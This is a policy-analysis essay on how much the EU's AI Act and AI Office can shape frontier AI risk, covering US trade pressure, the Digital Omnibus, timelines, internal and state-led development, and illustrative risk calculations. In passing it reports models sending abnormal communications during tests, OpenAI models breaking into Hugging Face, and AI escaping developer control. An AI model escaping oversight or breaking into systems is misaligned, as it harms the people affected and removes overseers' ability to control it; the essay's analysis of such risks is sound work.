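On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and the two sides spent much of that time negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By 10 September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't use. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency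 tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Abdullahi (2026) points out in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that ENISA can now check for itself what these models can do, instead of relying on what their developers say. That should help European banks and power companies protect themselves. The access is only weak evidence of the EU's power over developers. Regnier credited it to "constructive engagement". The AI Office had gained its powers five weeks earlier, which fits the idea that Anthropic preferred a friendly arrangement to a formal demand. But Anthropic made its promise before the Office had those powers, and the American controls account for part of the delay.

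ENISA's tests also have a different purpose from an evaluation under the AI Act. As a cyber agency, ENISA wants to know which European systems a model could break into. The AI Office must judge whether the developer has made the model safe enough, and it can order changes if the developer has not. ENISA could pass on its results, but if it needs Anthropic's goodwill to get the next version, it has a reason to be careful about how it uses them.

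### Tariffs, visa bans and trade talks

The June order shows what Washington can do, but its intentions towards EU digital law are clearer from its trade policy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance warned Europe to ease its regulation of technology. That month Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules burden American companies. In April the US mission in Brussels objected to the draft Code of Practice. Of these complaints, only that one was directly about frontier AI. The Commission published the Code in July anyway, with a full chapter on safety.

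Digital rules became part of the wider trade talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the United States capped tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that this didn't include its digital laws. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. The chip threat is more serious for AI, because the EU's planned gigafactories will run mainly on American chips. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the EU would have to change its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

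US pressure focused more on individual companies and people after the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. The US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had been responsible for the Digital Services Act. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

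Most of this anger concerns online speech, competition law and taxes. The AI Act's safety rules have attracted less of it, perhaps because the leading American developers have largely accepted them. But an official deciding whether to fine OpenAI will know what happened to Breton, and that the US government doesn't keep its disputes with Europe entirely separate.

By early December 2026, the threats had not made the EU repeal any of its main digital laws. The Commission refused Apple's request for more time under the Digital Markets Act in June and publicly mentioned a recall of AI models in September. Trump also has less freedom to impose tariffs quickly, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had used for many of them doesn't authorise tariffs. He can still use other trade laws, but the one best suited to a dispute over digital rules requires an investigation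 first.

It's harder to tell whether the threats have softened enforcement, since even a regulator that didn't fear retaliation might not have fined a frontier developer yet.

### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The EU did give way on some of its AI law in 2026. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, when American pressure was strong, and the final package changed the AI Act's timetable:

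| Rules | Old date | New date | Who they mostly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Employers, banks and their software suppliers |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Makers of machinery and medical devices |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Frontier developers, mostly American |
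| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Providers of image and video generators |

The EU kept to its schedule for the rules that bind American frontier developers most directly, and postponed rules that fall on many European businesses. If American pressure had been the main cause of the postponement, the EU would probably have delayed the rules for American developers instead. The new ban, which the Chinese business news site Yicai describes, also doesn't look like something the EU added to please Washington.

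In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted on the high-risk rules and nothing on general-purpose models. Their case was stronger for the high-risk rules, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Many governments weren't ready either. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the single point of contact for supervision, Yicai reports.

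Lobbying had already shaped the Act before Trump returned to office. Csernatoni writes that big technology companies, other industries and member states successfully pushed for more flexibility while the EU was negotiating it. France led the governments that wanted the national security exemption. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report that blamed restrictive and inconsistent rules for much of Europe's economic weakness. Each of these pressures gave the Commission a reason to loosen its rules regardless of who was US president.

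Similarly, the Commission's earlier decision to drop a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI was probably not a response to Vance's speech in Paris. The Commission announced the decision on the day of the speech, 11 February 2025, which made the decision look like surrender, but the Commission could hardly have rewritten its yearly programme in a few hours.

American influence could still be larger than this suggests. American companies also sell hiring software and other high-risk systems, and they lobbied alongside the Europeans. Csernatoni cites experts who think that American interests promote the idea that regulation is killing European innovation, so some of the complaints that EU officials hear from European start-ups may have originated with those interests. The EU may also have spared the general-purpose rules because American developers could accept them, in which case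 we don't yet know whether it would keep rules that they could not accept.

European industry and the EU's own lack of preparation probably explain most of the delay, though American pressure made it easier to agree on. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, because the EU did not postpone the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk even though it had an excuse and a legislative opportunity to do so. But companies have also learned that an AI Act deadline can move if enough of them are unready, and the frontier rules could be weakened in the same way, without any threat from Washington.

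### Whether American companies need Europe as much

American AI companies also depend on the EU, because they are spending enormous sums on data centres and need customers to pay for them. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, 15% of it from the EU, might be investing so heavily that its yearly profit is only $2.5 billion. Losing its $7.5 billion of European revenue could then turn that profit into a $5 billion loss, because most of its costs would stay the same. That would give it a strong reason to answer the AI Office's questions and fix a problem quietly.

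The loss would be smaller if the company could sell the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere, as it could in a shortage. Even so, this is a good argument against the fear that American developers will leave Europe. It is weaker when applied to the US government, which doesn't depend on any one company's sales. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw its newest products from paying customers everywhere, including Americans, over a risk that Anthropic considered minor, despite the company's need for European revenue.

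The US government does have some reasons not to cut off Europe's access to American AI. Exporting American AI is official US policy, and customers who fear losing access may choose Mistral or a Chinese open model next time. Threatening to cut Europe off would therefore work better than doing it regularly. American companies would also lobby against a cutoff. But they lobby against EU rules too, and they can ask the US government for help when they dislike an EU decision.

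Europe could retaliate. It buys over €100 billion more in services from the United States each year than it sells there, and American technology companies earn a good part of that. Under a 2023 law against economic coercion, the EU can restrict foreign companies' access to its services market and public contracts. But a large majority of member states would have to agree, and their interests differ. Poland relies heavily on American troops, Ireland on American companies' taxes and Germany on exports. Restrictions would also affect services that the EU's own hospitals and ministries use, and would harm them long before the losses showed in the American companies' accounts.

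Mutual dependence therefore protects some kinds of enforcement much better than others. An information request or a demand for better testing is a small burden for a developer, and neither the company nor the US government has much to gain from a trade war over it. A recall of the leading American model, which is the EU's strongest power, would be far more provocative, especially if US officials thought it would help China. The US could respond with tariffs or by restricting access to other models, and the Commission would have to decide whether Europe could withstand the retaliation.

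## How the answer depends on when, where and how advanced AI is built

People who agree about what powers the EU has can still disagree about whether it matters, because they expect different futures. Someone who expects a secret government project to build AGI in 2027 will see little use in a regulator that inspects commercial products, while someone who expects many companies to improve AI gradually until 2045 will think the regulator has plenty of time to learn its job. Most of the disagreement is about when transformative AI will arrive, where developers will build and use it, what will go wrong, and how many developers there will be.

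### When it arrives

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over frontier models in August 2026, five years and three months later. ChatGPT didn't exist when the drafting began. At the same pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would become enforceable in April 2032.

Some forecasters expect the decisive period to be over by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

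The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. Their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They projected the trend in several ways, and most of the projections fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several rely on data from one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

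The group's dates have also moved a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Progress has been slower than in their original scenario but faster than their later model predicted.

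In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to improve quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Two of them had earlier put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

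These views conflict less than they seem to. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. If only the first two are true, the EU will have little time to influence how companies build superintelligence, but European regulators, hospitals and employers could still decide how Europeans use it. Those decisions would matter a great deal for jobs and medicine, but much less if an AI escaped human control.

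Negele and colleagues take a middle view, considering AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A new law that took as long as the AI Act would come near the start of that period. They also quote a 2025 speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected this "already next year".

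People who are less worried about slow legislation usually argue that the EU already has the powers it needs. Mätzler notes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. The EU can also amend a law faster than it can write one. It proposed and adopted the Digital Omnibus in under nine months, although the Omnibus postponed duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones. The table compares how long different EU actions take, starting from December 2026.

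| EU action | Time needed | Ready by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a developer for information | Weeks | Yes |
| Amend the AI Act as fast as the Omnibus | 9 months | Possibly |
| Block new chip-making machines and so affect new models | 14 to 24 months | No |
| Open the first gigafactories | Until about mid-2028 | No |
| Write and enforce a law as slowly as the AI Act | 5 years and 3 months | No |

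On the shortest timelines, the EU's influence depends mostly on what the AI Office does with its present staff and powers. The Office may act slowly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and four months later the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, order or fine. If AI progress has doubled in speed, those four months brought as much progress as eight months used to.

More time would help the EU hire experts, learn from mistakes and persuade other governments. But a very long wait would make today's decisions less important. If transformative AI is 40 years away, lawmakers will have rewritten the AI Act several times by then.

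### Where developers build and use it

The EU has the most influence over AI that is sold commercially, because a developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules. It has less influence over a model that a company uses only internally, and almost none over one that a foreign army builds in secret.

Companies' best internal models are currently only about two months ahead of their public ones on average, according to a METR estimate cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The gap was longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. A company that plans to sell a model in two months already has to prepare its tests and its report for the AI Office, so the EU has some influence on the model before it reaches the market.

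This could change once a model is worth more to a company for doing research than for selling to customers. If a model doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would have a good reason not to let competitors use it. It might keep the model to itself for a year and sell Europeans a weaker one that satisfied every rule. The AI Office would then be supervising the weaker model while the company used the stronger one to design its successors.

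Pistillo argues that the AI Act may still apply. His most persuasive reading is that a company puts a model on the market when it builds the model into a system for its own staff to use in the EU. The Act exempts models made only for scientific research, but he thinks this exemption is narrow. Even if a court agreed with him, a company could probably avoid the rules by giving the model only to its staff in the United States.

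The EU would find it much harder to influence military and state projects. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). A president who believes this may not want to leave the most powerful models to private companies. He could hire a company to build one for the army, put officials in charge of the company's research or nationalise the company. The AI Office would have no right to inspect such a project, and the threat of losing European customers would have little effect because taxpayers would be funding it.

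European governments would then have to rely on diplomacy or on the project's need for chips, and the United States could retaliate if they threatened to restrict chip exports. European governments would also have to know that the project existed.

But a state project would probably use a frontier company's researchers, models and data centres, and it might keep some of the company's practices too. If EU rules had led the company to protect its weights better, an army would have good reason to keep that protection, but less reason to keep independent evaluators or incident reports for a foreign regulator. EU influence on commercial AI could therefore help make a later military project safer, though there is no example of this yet.

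### What goes wrong

An AI could escape its developers' control during training or testing, before anyone outside the company has used it. To prevent this, the EU would have to influence how developers work day to day. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications by its models during tests in May but let training continue. An EU rule could have helped then only if it had led someone at OpenAI to stop the run. A report to Brussels a few days later would have helped other companies learn from the mistake, but it wouldn't have contained the models.

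The EU has more influence over misuse after release, for example when a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack. The developer has time to test the model before release, the AI Office can ask for the results, and a filter can block many dangerous requests. The main problem is that the criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above leading American ones on a blind coding test, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). If open models are about four months behind closed ones, a filter on the best closed model keeps a dangerous ability from determined criminals for about that long.

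Four months could be enough to repair a software flaw but not to prepare for an engineered virus. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence. This is encouraging for Europe, because its governments can protect power grids or watch for new diseases without having to influence any AI developer. Resilience is less useful against a superintelligent system that can get around those defences.

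A third danger is concentration of power. A company's leaders might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, or a government might use AI to replace soldiers and officials who would have refused illegal orders. Concentration of power is not one of the four systemic risks that The Next Web lists from the Commission's guidance. The law may still cover it, since Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers must address. The AI Office could ask a developer how it checks for hidden loyalties, and EU competition law could block a merger between two leading companies. Neither would do much about a foreign government that already controlled the strongest models. Europe's best protection then would be good models and armed forces of its own.

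### How many developers there are

If one company is far ahead, the outcome depends largely on that company. The EU might need to change only one developer's behaviour, and a company with a long lead can be careful without losing it. But if the company develops its best model in secret or doesn't need European revenue, the EU may have no influence.

When several developers are at a similar level, each may fear that extra safety work will let the others overtake it. EU rules can reduce that fear by requiring the same work from every company that sells in Europe. Having several important developers also makes it more likely that one of them is European. Aird's *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* links a world with many important developers to slow, continuous progress and to dangers from misuse or from the way societies use AI. On this view, the conditions that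 favour EU influence tend to occur together.

More developers also mean more chances for an accident. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and EU rules halve that chance for those that sell in Europe:

- With one developer that sells in Europe, the rules cut the total risk from 2% to 1%.
- With ten developers, six of which sell in Europe, they cut it from about 18% to about 13%.

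The EU removes about five percentage points of risk in the second case instead of one, but the world is still far more dangerous than with a single developer. Most of the remaining risk comes from the four companies that don't sell in Europe. The EU can therefore matter more in a world with many developers even if that world is no better.

### Three possible futures

A simple calculation shows how much these expectations affect the answer. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a safety practice, such as stopping a training run when a model tries to escape, would remove 5% of the existential risk from AI, but developers won't adopt it unless the EU makes them. The table gives the EU's chance of making them adopt it in three futures, and the probabilities that two forecasters give to each future.

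| Future | EU's chance of success | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret or state-led development | 1% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Commercial development for a world market | 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Slow progress with many developers | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

To find the expected reduction in risk, each forecaster multiplies the EU's chance in each future by the probability of that future, adds the results and multiplies the total by 5%:

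A: (0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%) × 5% = 8.4% × 5% = 0.42%

B: (0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 20%) × 5% = 3.3% × 5% ≈ 0.17%

Forecaster A rates the EU's importance about two and a half times as high as Forecaster B does, although they agree completely about what the EU can achieve in each future. To narrow the gap, they would have to discuss whether governments will take over AI development. Arguing about the AI Office's budget or the wording of the Code wouldn't help.

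A gives secret development a probability of 40%, but it accounts for only about 5% of the benefit. Almost all the benefit comes from futures in which the EU has a real chance, so A would gain little from a better estimate of the EU's 1% chance under secret development. If the EU's chance in the commercial future were 30% instead of 10%, A's total would nearly double, to 0.82%.

The calculation also assumes that all three futures are equally dangerous. Secret development may be more dangerous, because outsiders can't spot mistakes and a government in a race may take more risks. If the existential risk were 20% in the secret future and 5% in the other two, A's figure would fall from 0.42% to about 0.22%. The EU has the least influence in the future that is likely to be most dangerous, which may be the biggest weakness in the case that the EU matters.

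Even so, a relative reduction of 0.42% could be worth a lot. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would lower that chance by 0.042 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save about 3.4 million lives in expectation, or about 1.3 million on B's lower estimate. Governments spend large sums on far smaller benefits. But these totals cover everything the EU does about this practice, so they don't show that one more official or campaign would achieve much. They also leave out the possibility that the EU makes things worse.

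### Whether EU influence could do harm

If the EU also has a 3% chance in each future of making a mistake that raises the risk by 5%, Forecaster A's net benefit falls from 0.42% to 0.27%, and Forecaster B's falls to just 0.015%. People who expect the EU to have little influence therefore have the most reason to worry about its mistakes, since they expect fewer successes to offset them.

The most common version of this worry is that EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, which rely more on their home market. For this to make the world more dangerous, several other things also have to be true:

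- EU rules slow a company's research as well as its European product launches.
- The delay is long enough to change who builds AGI first.
- The Chinese government or a Chinese company would use AGI worse than an American one.
- Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do reliably what its developers intend, is easy enough that the winner can control what it builds.

The first two assumptions look weak. A company can usually confine a delay to Europe and carry on with its research. If compliance took up 1% of its research time, it would lose less than four days of progress a year, which is small compared with an American lead of several months. A ban on certain kinds of training could slow research more, but the AI Act contains no such ban for frontier models.

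The third assumption is a political judgement, and many Europeans would share it. They might still be uneasy about a single American winner, especially after June 2026, when the US government cut off their access to two frontier models.

The fourth is the most important. If alignment is hard, the first country to build AGI may lose control of it, and everyone has reason to want a slower race. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect that if American companies build one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In that case, the AI Act's security duties could protect an American lead more than a few days of compliance work would reduce it.

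Some opponents of strict rules argue that Europe loses whether alignment is hard or easy, because the rules would drive American companies out of the EU. The companies would still build a dangerous AI if alignment is hard, and Europeans would miss out on the benefits if it is easy. But a company that dislikes a rule usually has less drastic options than leaving, such as launching later in Europe. The argument is stronger in a very fast race in which the companies no longer need revenue. The EU would then have little influence over the danger, but it could still make Europe poorer by keeping useful models out.

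EU rules could also make weak standards hard to change. Developers now have staff, documents and contracts built around the Code of Practice, which gives them a reason to resist a different approach. Other governments may treat the Code as sufficient, as OpenAI asked California to do. Politicians might worry less about the risks because every leading company has submitted its report, even though each company set its own level of acceptable risk. Herbosch warns that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, so a company could keep quiet about a serious warning sign and still truthfully say it had followed the law.

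Technical rules can go out of date especially quickly. As algorithms improve, models will need less compute to reach the same capabilities, so they will fall below the AI Act's compute threshold. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate smaller models individually. American states haven't treated the Code as the most they can require, since California requires reports on internal use that go beyond it. Weak standards are most dangerous if a federal law adopts them and overrides stricter state rules.

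Compliance costs could add to the concentration of power. If the required tests cost $50 million, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion a year. Mistral expected revenue of only about $60 million in 2025, so the same tests would have taken most of it. The AI Act's explanatory notes partly address this by stating that duties should be proportionate to the type of provider. But a small company can release a dangerous model too, so regulators can't reduce its duties very far without giving up some safety.

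The last worry is that American politicians could present AI safety as a European trick to hold back American companies, which would make it harder for safety-minded people in Washington to pass laws. A badly judged recall would make this backlash more likely, especially if the model turned out to be harmless. So far, though, safety rules have attracted support from both American parties. The Next Web reports that days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would require developers of expensive models to be able to shut them down.

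The worry that talking about AGI would persuade politicians to race for it may have been a good reason for caution in 2022. By late 2026, the American president was telling the United Nations that the winner of superintelligence wins everything, and the Commission was building data centres for frontier models. European officials can hardly start a race by talking about AGI now, because one is already under way, but they can still make it worse if they present every safety problem as a reason for Europe to build a competitor.
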